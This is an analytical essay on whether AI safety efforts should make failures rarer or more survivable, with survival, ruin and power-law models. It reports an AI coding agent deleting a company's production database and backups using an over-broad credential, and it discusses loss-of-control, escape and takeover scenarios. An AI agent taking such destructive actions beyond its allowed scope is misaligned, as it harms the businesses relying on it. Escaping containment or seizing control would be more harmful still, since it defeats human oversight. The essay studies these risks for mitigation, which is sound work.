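# Making AI Failures Survivable Rather Than Rarer

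## Frequency, severity and recovery

How much harm artificial intelligence (AI) does over the long run depends on how often AI systems fail badly and on how much of the damage lasts. Most safety research on the most advanced systems aims to make failures rarer. Developers train models to behave as intended, test them before release and try to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. A smaller body of work is based on the assumption that some failures will happen anyway, and covers how a company, an industry or a whole society could carry on afterwards. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) found that the literature on humans losing control of AI dealt almost exclusively with prevention.

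In April 2026, an AI agent (a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on live computer systems) with permission to change the records of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, deleted the company's database partway through a routine job, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). One remedy is to make another deletion less likely, by using a better model or requiring a person to approve anything destructive. The other is to keep copies where the agent cannot reach them, so that the company can recover from the next deletion with an hour's work instead of going out of business.

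The cloud provider, Railway, describes both remedies in its account. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* explains that the agent had found a credential that opened the customer's entire account, when a narrower one would have been enough. Railway has since put a 48-hour delay on deletions of this kind, during which the customer can undo them. It also keeps disaster backups offsite, and it reports that the customer got all the data back. The OECD record lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, so even for this one failure, the severity depends on when it is measured.

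### The basic terms

A *failure* is an event in which an AI system, or people using one, causes serious unintended or unlawful harm. This includes harm caused by an agent that misreads its instructions and by a criminal who uses a correctly working model to break into a hospital network. *Frequency*, written λ, is the expected number of failures a year, and *severity* is how much damage one failure does before it stops. If a company runs a thousand agents, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of wiping the company's records in a given year, λ is two. Better agents might lower λ to one without reducing the damage from each deletion. Moving the backups where the agents can't reach them would reduce that damage, but λ would still be two.

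Severity depends heavily on the *blast radius*, which is everything a single failure can reach and damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's blast radius as everything one mistake can touch before someone has to make a new decision to authorise it. Credentials, network routes and other services that act on the agent's behalf all extend the radius, and a warning in the agent's instructions does not shrink it. The radius is usually wide to begin with. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), an experiment that varies permissions and recovery arrangements separately, starts with the access that vendors' quickstart guides provide. In most of the database engines it covers, that means an account with unlimited powers, and in some it means no login at all. Narrow permissions are a form of *containment*, which means keeping a failure inside a set boundary,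 but they also prevent some failures outright. Containment and prevention therefore overlap more than the simple case for making failures survivable suggests.

*Recoverability* is the capacity to restore what matters after a failure, judged by whether it can be done and how long it takes. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into those that allow exact restoration, those that allow only compensation, those that are difficult to recover from and those with irreversible effects. A deleted file with a good snapshot can be restored exactly. A mistaken payment may allow only compensation, and nobody can recall a customer list once strangers have copied it. On this account, an undo command alone does not ensure recovery. Someone must still hold the earlier state, have the authority to restore it and have checked that the restoration works. The restoration must also not destroy work done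 since, and nothing irreversible can have reached the outside world in the meantime.

A *terminal failure* is one from which recovery is impossible. For the company, that would be the deletion of every copy of records it cannot trade without. For humanity, it would be extinction or the permanent loss of human control. The *terminal share*, written q, is the fraction of failures that are terminal. Neither remedy has to lower both λ and q, and much of the argument over strategy is about which is easier to lower.

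*Resilience* is the ability to withstand, recover from and adapt to harm. Official usage is often wider, which causes some confusion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts measures that "resist" a shock by making it less likely, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the materials for a dangerous pathogen. Under that definition, a government could spend its whole resilience budget on prevention.

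Protective measures act at different points on the way to harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain in which someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a way that could do harm, that use causes an initial harm, and wider impact follows. Its example is a criminal who uses AI to write deceptive emails and steal an arms manufacturer's secrets. The firm can make staff contact details harder to find, which discourages the attempt. It can train staff to spot the emails, so that the attempt fails. Or it can plant false documents on its servers, so that the stolen files are worth less to a buyer. The first two measures lower the frequency of harm, since an email that fools nobody does no serious harm, and only the third lowers the severity of a successful theft.

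### One agent, a shared service, a whole society

The company with the deleted records faces this choice at the smallest scale, a single action by one agent. This is also the easiest scale to handle because the loss is obvious, permissions limit what the agent can affect, and a working backup can reverse nearly all the damage.

Failures are harder to recover from when many firms depend on the same service. Suppose fifty lenders rent the same model to assess loan applications. The model is then a *single point of failure*, a component whose loss brings down everything that depends on it. It can also fail while still running. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) describes a model that scores every application on time and meets every availability measure, while its decisions become steadily less accurate because the population of applicants has changed. European and British resilience rules for finance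 apply to such systems, but a regime that checks only whether the service responded, and not whether it responded correctly, will miss many of these errors. Backups are little help because no data has been lost and yesterday's copy of the model has the same fault. They also can't undo the harm to applicants who were wrongly rejected and have since had to make other plans.

When a failure affects a whole society, it can also damage the systems needed for recovery. Electricity supports communications, which support logistics and emergency services. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a later breakdown in such a chain can hinder the response to an earlier one. In a mild example from Bengio and colleagues, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline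 staff from getting to work.

For this reason, success at one scale does not establish success at the next. A company restoring its database relies heavily on its surroundings: the cloud provider is still there, the power is on, and the engineers can be reached. An industry can rely on the rest of the economy in the same way, but humanity as a whole has no one outside it to rely on. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* calls it a fallacy of composition to infer success at a larger scale from success at a smaller one. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.) Its example is a shoe company, whose founders get many tries at designing a good shoe but only one try at the company. Success at a larger scale does not establish success at a smaller one either, since a deletion can destroy one company without noticeably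 affecting its industry.

For failures at this largest scale, Gruetzemacher usefully distinguishes loss-of-control scenarios in which regaining control is "extremely costly" from those in which it is "impossible". Only the first kind calls for a response plan, since there is nothing left to plan for in the second. Physical shutdown switches that only humans control, or hardware that executes commands only with cryptographic authorisation, could turn some "impossible" cases into "extremely costly" ones, so the share of scenarios that are unrecoverable may depend partly on engineering.

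### Permanent and temporary exposure

How much recovery matters depends on how long the danger lasts. Under *permanent exposure*, the danger of AI failure never ends and people must keep managing it. The alternative is a short dangerous period that ends, for better or worse.

Writers on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or long-term future) distinguish state risks from step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from passing into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the passage takes. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and offers AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes the same view of superintelligence. Total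 risk would spike when it arrived and then probably stop growing, either because the catastrophe had happened or because the new system could prevent any further ones. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) describe a broader version of the idea, which they find in Derek Parfit, Carl Sagan and Toby Ord, that humanity is living through a "time of perils" that will end in stability or ruin.

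The case for expecting permanent exposure is less clear-cut. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack. Companies are now adding unpredictable agents to systems that already fit that description, and Jackson concludes that planners should assume "normal AI accidents" will occur. This argument supports expecting a steady flow of ordinary failures more than a steady chance of terminal ones, which also requires assuming that no later system, treaty or technology ever rules out the worst outcomes. Nobody can show today whether that assumption is true, so a strategy that works only if the danger ends relies on an unproven outcome.

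Whether a yearly risk is tolerable depends on how long it lasts. Suppose the chance of a terminal failure is 1% every year. Over five years, the total chance is just under 5%, which some governments might accept for a large enough benefit. Over a century, it is about 63%. Keeping the total for the century to 5% would require a yearly chance of around 1 in 2,000.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates the same contrast with a patient who has severe heart disease. The patient can live with a small daily risk of death that adds up, or accept one dangerous operation that may lead to many healthy years. Bostrom compares the disease to life without superintelligence and the operation to building it. Permanent exposure to AI failures makes AI resemble the disease too, as if surviving the operation left the patient with a new chronic condition.

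A society that expects five dangerous years can run its institutions at full capacity and draw down its stockpiles, because it will have time to rebuild afterwards. If it expects the danger to last, it has to replace whatever it uses and choose precautions that people will still keep up three generations from now.

### Small failures that are not harmless

Severity and recoverability are different properties of a failure, though they are easily confused. If an agent deletes a week of sales figures, the failure is small even if nobody ever recovers them, whereas wiping every record the company holds is a large failure even if good offsite copies make it repairable. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish how bad a catastrophe is at the time from what it does to humanity's future. They add that permanent disempowerment need not begin with a disaster, because people could gradually hand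 authority to AI systems until they had no realistic way to take it back.

Some failures are harder to spot because they do little damage themselves but use up the capacity to absorb the next one. This capacity, the *reserve*, is the amount of damage a system or society can take and still recover. Suppose the company restores its records from its only clean backup but spoils the backup while doing so. It has lost nothing a customer would notice, but one more mistake with its records could force it to close. An incident report that recorded only the damage would make this failure look less serious than the loss of the sales figures.

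Yudkowsky's essay gives a purer example. In November 1982 NASA engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections, and NASA never regained contact. If the machine had been within reach, a technician would have fixed the same mistake in an afternoon.

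Recovery can also use up reserve. The most drastic measures Gruetzemacher describes against an out-of-control AI include shutting down power supplies, which would do terrible harm to everyone who depends on them. A society that stopped an AI this way might be much less able to stop another.

### Three positions and four questions

People who favour survivability think some failures will keep happening no matter what anyone does, so the priority should be to make sure people can recover from them. Jackson makes a similar argument, though mainly about accumulating damage well short of a national catastrophe.

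Those who favour prevention argue that the first serious failure of a sufficiently powerful AI may be impossible to recover from, so preventing it must take priority. Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues that other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful systems.

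Those who favour a mix hold that no single layer of protection is reliable enough on its own, so effort should go to prevention, response and recovery together. Bengio and colleagues present resilience as one such added layer, but concede that there is little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats incident response and resilience as necessary, particularly where prevention is difficult.

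Whether a society can survive repeated AI failures depends on four things. The first is whether anyone can confine the damage, especially when the system causing it is trying to escape. The second is whether backups fail together. Ten reserve systems that run on the same model, or need the same power station, may give no more protection than one. Engineers call their simultaneous loss for one shared reason a *common-cause failure*. The third is the speed of recovery. If failures arrive every two years and recovery takes three, society will run out of reserves even if it could have repaired the damage from each failure alone. The fourth is whether surviving failures makes later ones less dangerous. The yearly risk may fall far enough to make even a very long exposure survivable if people learn from the failures, but it may rise if they mostly learn that they got away with it.

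## How recoverability sets the long-run odds of survival

Whether a society gains more from making failures rarer or milder depends on how failures could destroy it. If each failure either ends the society or does no lasting damage, the frequency of failures and the share that are fatal matter equally. If damage can build up faster than people repair it, making failures milder helps far more than making them rarer. If an occasional failure is far larger than all the others, the answer depends on how quickly failures become rarer as their size increases, which nobody has measured for AI.

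### Only terminal failures count

Take a society that recovers fully from every failure that isn't terminal. Failures arrive at random, λ a year on average, and a share q of them are terminal. Terminal failures then arrive at an average rate of λq a year, and the chance of reaching year T without one is

exp(−λqT)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. With two failures a year and a terminal share of 1%, λq is 0.02. Survival is about 90% over five years and 14% over a century. In that century the society would expect 200 failures, two of them terminal, and 14% is the chance of getting none when the average is two.

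Halving either λ or q raises the odds of surviving the century to about 37%, because survival depends only on their product. But halving λ makes the century easier to live through, with about 100 serious failures rather than the 200 that remain when q is halved.

A measure aimed at λ can also change q. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that if the catastrophes prevented are mostly recoverable, a larger share of those that remain will be terminal. Suppose better testing removes half of all failures, every one of them recoverable. λ falls from two to one, q rises from 1% to 2%, and the odds of survival do not change. A government would therefore need to track λq, because it would think the risk had halved if it counted only failures and doubled if it looked only at the terminal share.

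The term λq leaves out the gradual handover of authority to AI systems, so Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for it. If the handover had a 0.5% chance of becoming irreversible each year, the chance of surviving the century would drop from 14% to 8%. Eliminating every terminal failure would then raise the chance of survival only to 61%.

The assumption that failures arrive at random and at a steady rate has some precedent. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) found no trend in the number of conflicts over the past 500 years, and large wars appeared to follow this pattern. AI fits this assumption less well because its use and its abilities are both growing fast, so the constant λ here is a simplification.

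### A danger that stays constant

If the annual rate of terminal failures, λq, stays fixed above zero, the probability of survival approaches zero over time. At a rate of 0.02, the average wait for a terminal failure is 50 years. Halving the rate only delays the failure, to an average of 100 years.

*Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to calculate the value of protection against extinction when the risk is constant. The model assumes that every century carries the same extinction risk r and that every century humanity survives has the same value v. The expected value of the future is then v(1−r)/r, which equals four centuries' worth of value at a risk of 20% per century and 999 centuries' worth at 0.1%.

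If this century's risk is cut by a fraction f and the risk in all later centuries stays the same, the gain is f times v, whatever r is. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by f times r, and surviving is worth v/r, which counts this century and the expected future after it. The r cancels when these are multiplied. When r is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk, but the expected future it protects is shorter. Even eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth only one extra century.

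Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but the result also bears on what kind of protection to choose. Under the survival formula above, blocking every terminal failure for ten years would add ten years to the expected time before one occurs, and the danger would then return unchanged. Lasting measures do better, though perhaps less than one would hope. Thorstad calculates that if the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% is worth 45 centuries.

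Survival over geological time requires far lower risk. *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, a digest of a later Thorstad paper, considers a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years. Even that chance requires an existential risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Ord estimates the risk from all causes this century at one in six.

Protection today could be enormously valuable if we are in a "time of perils" that ends soon. Thorstad's figures show how much the length of that period matters. With a risk of 20% per century that later falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, but less than half a century if it lasts twenty. Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom, growing wealth or settling other planets will bring about such a drop, but sets aside in a footnote the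 argument that advanced AI might end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single manager of risks. The case against a short dangerous period is therefore weakest for AI.

### A danger that fades

The probability of survival can stay above zero forever if the yearly risk, λq, falls fast enough that its sum over all future time is finite. If λq starts at 0.02 and decays continuously at 5% a year, the total is 0.02/0.05 = 0.4, and the probability of survival levels off at exp(−0.4), about 67%. Either halving the starting risk or doubling the rate of decline would raise this to 82%.

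Catastrophe can still be certain eventually even if the risk declines every year. For example, if the yearly risk falls in proportion to one over the number of years elapsed, the sum of the yearly risks still grows without limit.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason for the risk to fall. In their model, technology grows steadily and makes both consumption and catastrophe easier, and a planner decides how much potential consumption to give up for safety. At first people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them, so the planner gives up nothing and the risk rises. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up more of it for safety and the risk starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the similar curve that some economists have proposed for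 pollution and income.

Whether the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, the risk eventually falls exponentially, which is fast enough. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a positive constant. The model also requires that society can always lower the risk without consuming less than before, by spending the gains from new technology on safety. If that were never possible, only giving up consumption altogether would avert catastrophe.

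Their worked simulation sets γ at 1.5, growth at 2% a year and the present risk at 0.1% a year, and gives about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely from today. The risk eventually shrinks by only 0.4% a year, so survival depends heavily on the starting risk. If the risk started at the 2% a year used above and declined at that pace, the total risk would be 5 and the chance of survival under 1%.

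Halting progress is therefore unsafe if the risk comes from technologies that already exist, because the danger stays at its current level and catastrophe eventually happens. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate. They accept that a complete halt is safest for step risks, which come from developing something new.

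Thorstad raised two objections to an earlier version of this model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. The first was that the danger in it came from consumption, whereas risks from AI and engineered pathogens come mainly from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner now make the risk depend directly on technology and consider the new model robust to his criticism. The second objection is harder to answer. The results assume a planner who allocates resources optimally, while real governments tend to neglect safety because most of the benefit goes to other countries and later generations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their conclusions about faster growth. I read the model as showing that a rich society would have the resources to make the danger fade, not as a forecast that it will.

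### Damage that builds up between repairs

The survival formula doesn't cover a society that recovers only partly before the next blow. Insurers have worked on a version of this problem for over a century. An insurer starts with a reserve, takes in premiums at a steady rate and pays out claims of random size at random times. It is ruined if the reserve ever drops below zero. The standard treatment is the Cramér–Lundberg model, which *Exit identities for Lévy processes observed at Poisson arrival times* (2014) writes out for claims of the simplest kind.

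For AI failures, let u be the reserve at the start, c the amount of damage society can repair in a year and μ the average damage from one failure. Let the damage follow an exponential distribution, in which each extra unit of damage makes a failure rarer by the same factor. Provided that repair outpaces average damage, so that c is greater than λμ, the chance of ever being ruined is

ψ = (λμ/c) · exp(−u(1/μ − λ/c))

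Suppose one failure occurs a year and does one unit of damage on average. Society can repair 1.25 units a year and starts with a reserve of 10. The chance of ruin is then about 11%. Ruin nearly always comes from several failures that occur before repair has caught up. A single failure is very unlikely to cause it from a full reserve, since only about one in 22,000 does more than 10 units of damage.

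The table shows the effect of improving one thing at a time. The last column, explained below, applies when the reserve cannot grow above its starting level.

| Change | Chance of eventual ruin, reserve free to grow | Average wait for ruin, reserve capped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | about 120 years |
| Double the reserve | 1.5% | about 1,300 years |
| Double the repair speed | 0.1% | about 1,100 years |
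| Halve the frequency | 0.1% | about 2,200 years |
| Halve the severity | 0.00025% | about 450,000 years |

Halving severity beats halving frequency by a factor of about 400 in the middle column. Measured in average failures, the reserve can initially absorb 10, and society can repair 1.25 a year. If each failure is half as large, the same reserve can absorb 20 and society can repair 2.5 a year. Halving severity is therefore equivalent to doubling both the reserve and the repair speed, and these two improvements compound because the reserve sits inside an exponent. Halving frequency improves only the balance between damage and repair.

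This is the best mathematical support for survivability, but the formula unrealistically assumes that the reserve can grow forever. In a society that survives its first few decades, unspent repair capacity keeps accumulating, which is why the chance of eventual ruin can stay well below 100%. Real reserves have limits, such as a hospital's full staffing level or the amount of grain a society will store.

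Insurers face the same limit when they pay spare money to shareholders. *Optimal dividend payments under a time of ruin constraint* (Hernández and Junca, 2014) studies the trade-off between payouts and survival. For exponential claims, an insurer maximises payouts by handing over everything above a fixed level, but minimises the chance of ruin by paying out nothing. Once the reserve has a ceiling, a long enough run of bad luck will eventually ruin the insurer, so it can only delay ruin.

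That wait is still well worth lengthening. With the reserve capped at 10 and full at the start, ruin takes about 120 years to arrive on average, even though the earlier calculation put the society's chance of ruin at only 11%. Halving severity extends the average to about 450,000 years. The cap also makes halving the frequency better than doubling the repair speed. Both produce the same pattern of damage and repair, but halving the frequency makes it unfold at half the pace, so ruin takes twice as long to arrive.

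The calculation also treats reserve, repair and severity as independent, although they are not. Gruetzemacher notes that inadequate resilience puts more of the burden on recovery and makes it slower and costlier, so a small reserve also slows repair. Small losses of repair capacity can greatly increase the chance of ruin. With a growing reserve, that chance rises from 11% to 37% if c falls from 1.25 to 1.1, and reaches 100% if c falls to 1, regardless of the initial reserve.

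### When one failure can dwarf the rest

The huge advantage of milder failures depends on assuming that damage follows an exponential distribution, which makes enormous failures almost impossible. In the example, the probability that a failure exceeds the whole reserve is one in 22,000. Halving the average damage squares that probability, reducing it to about one in 485 million.

Many kinds of disaster are not like this. Their sizes roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is

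P(X > x) = (s/x)^α

for any x above the minimum size s. The exponent α sets how quickly large events become rare. If α is 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. If α is 1, they are only ten times as rare.

Suppose any failure above some fixed size is fatal. Halving s halves the size of every failure, which divides the chance that a given failure is fatal, and so the yearly number of fatal failures, by 2 to the power α. Halving the frequency of failures divides that yearly number by 2. Halving severity therefore prevents more fatal failures than halving frequency if α is above 1, the same number if α is 1, and fewer if α is below 1.

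*Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects estimates of exponents at or below 1 for cost overruns in information technology projects, fraud in firms, and deaths in major earthquakes and pandemics. At such values the expected loss is infinite, and the average of past losses mostly reflects how large the worst event so far happened to be. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) concludes from the pandemic data that nobody should base risk management on an expected average. The ruin formula doesn't help here either, because no speed of repair can exceed λμ if μ is infinite.

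The nearest evidence for AI comes from cyberattacks and software faults that hit many organisations at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify more than 150 such events from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024. They ranked the events by number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims in each year. A power law was a plausible fit, with an α of 0.74 in the notation used here, which means an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. At that exponent, halving the size of every event divides the number of fatal ones by only 1.67. To halve the number of fatal events, as halving the number of all events would, each event would have to be about 61% smaller.

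I would not rely heavily on the 0.74. It describes numbers of victims, not economic losses, and Henderson and colleagues found that two distributions with thinner tails fitted the data about as well. They extrapolate an average wait of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years, for an event a hundred times the largest in their data. They also think the pure power law may be too pessimistic, because people react. During the NotPetya attack, for example, unaffected companies switched off their computers to avoid infection.

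If a hard cap on damage keeps every failure below the fatal threshold, the chance of a fatal failure is zero whatever the value of α. Even a cap that held in only 99 failures out of 100, regardless of their size, would cut fatal failures a hundredfold. Getting the same result by shrinking every failure would mean making them about 500 times smaller at an α of 0.74, or ten times smaller at an α of 2. But the cap would achieve very little if the one failure in a hundred that broke through was always the largest.

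Some losses have natural caps, but these are rarely low enough to be useful. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a power law with an upper limit fitted the sizes of large hacks well, and put that limit in the tens of billions of records. War deaths are also capped, because a war cannot kill more people than exist. Without that cap, the data in the study of violent conflicts cited earlier would seem to imply an infinite average death toll, which would make humanity's annihilation only a matter of time. With the cap, the average is finite, though at least 1.5 times what the historical record suggests. But a cap equal to the whole population does not prevent extinction, so people have to build a much lower one.

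### Which model fits which failure

The survival formula suits all-or-nothing failures, such as an attempt by a very capable system to take permanent control. Either the attempt fails and society carries on, or it succeeds and society cannot recover. Reserves and repair crews matter only if they affect whether the attempt succeeds. For this kind of failure, recoverability has no built-in advantage over prevention, and the choice between them depends on whether λ or q is easier to reduce.

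The ruin formula suits a steady stream of moderate harm, such as the deleted databases, service outages and hospital break-ins that agents and their users already cause. Each failure is survivable on its own, but a backlog of unrepaired harm is dangerous. In this setting, making failures smaller helps most, noticeably more than repairing them faster.

Power laws suit failures that spread, such as attacks on widely shared software and pathogens designed with AI's help. For these failures, a boundary that stops the spread helps more than a general reduction in damage. The same kind of failure can also fit different models. A faulty update usually disables a few firms and fits the model for moderate harms, but one that reaches every firm at once fits a power law.

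Nobody has calibrated any of the three for AI. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) comes closest to measuring severity directly, by grading the errors of 21 language models. A stretched exponential, which thins out more slowly than an exponential, fitted 13 of them best, and a clean power law fitted none. But the grading scale has only eight levels above zero, so it can't show how severity is distributed among the rarest and worst errors, and a badly wrong answer is very different from damage to society. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that incidents per unit of use seem to be falling while the largest losses per incident rise. λ could still be rising or falling, because it also depends on the amount of use. If use triples while the rate per use halves, λ rises by half.

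With so little data on AI failures, modellers borrow data from similar systems. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over the picking. The modeller starts with data on robots without AI, then adds a small probability of an extreme failure drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Experts choose both that probability and the heaviness of the tail, and revise them as evidence arrives. This is a reasonable way to price a warehouse's risk, but estimates of the long-run odds of survival depend almost entirely on those two guesses. *R-BED* (2026), a stricter framework for evaluating AI systems, reports stress scenarios and bounds instead of a tail figure when no defensible loss distribution exists.

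The terminal share, q, is the hardest number to estimate because a society can only observe failures it survived. Suppose it survives 200 serious failures, two a year for a century. If q were 1%, it would have had a 13% chance of surviving them all, and if q were 1.5%, about a 5% chance. A century of successful recoveries would therefore not show that the terminal share was below 1%.

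## The case for making failures survivable

Nobody can list AI failures in advance or measure what share of them will be terminal. Given this uncertainty, people who favour survivability argue that someone has to think of a failure to prevent it, whereas money, spare capacity and working backups also help against failures no one imagined.

### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out the argument in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and new drugs. Its chapter *Anticipation versus resilience* contrasts two ways of dealing with danger. Under anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and stop them before they do damage, for example by banning a drug. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they have appeared, as when a drug industry can invent treatments for new diseases.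 Anticipation is the better strategy if people know what will go wrong, when, how badly and what to do about it, and then do it, but Wildavsky considered those conditions strict.

Prevention can also weaken a society's ability to recover, as Wildavsky argued in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Possible evils are endless compared with those that have happened, so guarding against all of them uses up resources that people would need for a surprise. It also favours large organisations, which tend to respond to a surprise in the same way and may all be wrong together. But Wildavsky accepted that leaving everything to resilience would overload the capacity to respond. For energy, he proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and keeping several sources of power in use.

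The resources that make a society resilient are mostly general-purpose. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky list wealth, knowledge, organisational capacity, energy and communications. They cite an estimate that a 15% rise in income improves the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every workplace hazard. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because richer people differ from poorer ones in many other ways. General resources are also less dependable after an AI failure than after the release of a bad drug, since a serious AI failure could disable the energy and communications needed for recovery.

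### Accidents that no one designed

Charles Perrow's theory of inevitable accidents, on which Jackson draws, gives a more specific reason to expect surprises. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow traced them to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. Tight coupling means processes run fast and in a fixed order, so a fault spreads before anyone can isolate it.

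Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives examples of each. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when part of it fails, people can at least understand why. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer is absent, someone else can teach the class. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, four faults coincided. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of the four alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor's core melted.

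Simplifying the connections between parts makes such accidents rarer, while loosening the coupling keeps them small. AI agents can make the connections more complex, because companies use them to link previously separate systems, and can tighten the coupling, because they act faster than a person can step in.

Perrow's work only partly supports the case for survivability. On this theory, unforeseeable accidents are rare, and most accidents come from preventable single faults. Perrow counts two of the worst industrial disasters on record among the avoidable ones: the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. Where a system could kill hundreds of people in a single accident, Perrow advised abandoning it, shrinking it sharply or redesigning it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Risky business* quotes Perrow's later conclusion that "prevention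 and mitigation will always fall short", so people should reduce the size of vulnerable targets. For AI, that might mean refusing to let one model run every bank's lending, however good the recovery plan.

Perrow's work also offers some support for a low terminal share. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years with the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal, because a catastrophe also requires wind in the wrong direction, a crowd of people nearby and no warning. But a society that counts on these conditions not coinciding is relying on luck, whereas survivability requires building protections that work even when they do.

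### Competing in a world of AI accidents

Jackson's July 2026 paper applies Perrow's argument to national strategy. If "normal AI accidents" keep happening, a country's gain from AI is what remains after subtracting the losses they cause. Jackson therefore separates the sprint to build the most advanced AI from the marathon of using it, and argues that a country could lose the sprint and still win the marathon.

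The paper describes four futures between abundance and catastrophe. All four assume that AI brings large benefits and differ only in the costs. In the mildest, accidents are small and local, and cost little. In the second, larger or more frequent accidents cancel most of the benefit. In the third, which Jackson compares to a wildfire, damage spreads between firms and perhaps countries, and total costs slightly exceed the benefits. In the fourth, a firestorm, costs far exceed the benefits but stop short of human extinction. The scenarios are illustrative, and their graphs plot notional figures, not data.

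In the two middle futures, Jackson imagines a runner-up that adopts advanced AI later than the leader but has 5% lower losses, and it eventually pulls ahead in both. Suppose the leader gains 100 a year from AI and loses 90 to accidents, for a net gain of 10. A rival that starts five years later and keeps its losses 5% lower loses 85.5 and nets 14.5. Its total gains catch up with the leader's about 16 years after the leader started. But if the leader loses only 20 a year to accidents, 5% lower losses save the rival just 1 a year, and catching up takes about 400 years.

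Resilient countries would therefore overtake faster adopters soon enough to matter only if accidents wiped out most of AI's benefits, or if their advantage were much larger than 5%. The example also assumes that the leader never learns to reduce its losses, and that AI accidents don't harm the runner-up until it adopts the technology. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with accidents that spread from one actor to another like a wildfire.

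Jackson's practical proposals don't depend on the race. Many of them work like firebreaks, keeping a failure from spreading. A firm can cap the number of orders an agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake does not turn one order into thousands. Power and water companies can keep their manual controls working. Data centres can develop ways to shut down one customer's misbehaving system without cutting off everyone else's, which is difficult today because one customer's activity is hard to distinguish from the rest. Local officials can find out in advance whether they have the legal authority to disconnect a data centre.

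Firms may not do enough of this voluntarily. Jackson recalls a problem researchers described after the September 11, 2001 attacks. If damage can arrive through a careless neighbour's network, a careful firm gets less for its money and has less reason to spend it. Jackson suggests that cooperation between businesses or leadership from government could fix this, and says that none of it is an argument against prevention.

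### A single chokepoint or many defences

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object in particular to prevention that relies on keeping powerful models from people who would misuse them. Their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, argues that a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. The main defences therefore belong at later stages, with people who can make that distinction. Email filters can catch fraudulent messages, browsers can block fake websites, and firms that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders.

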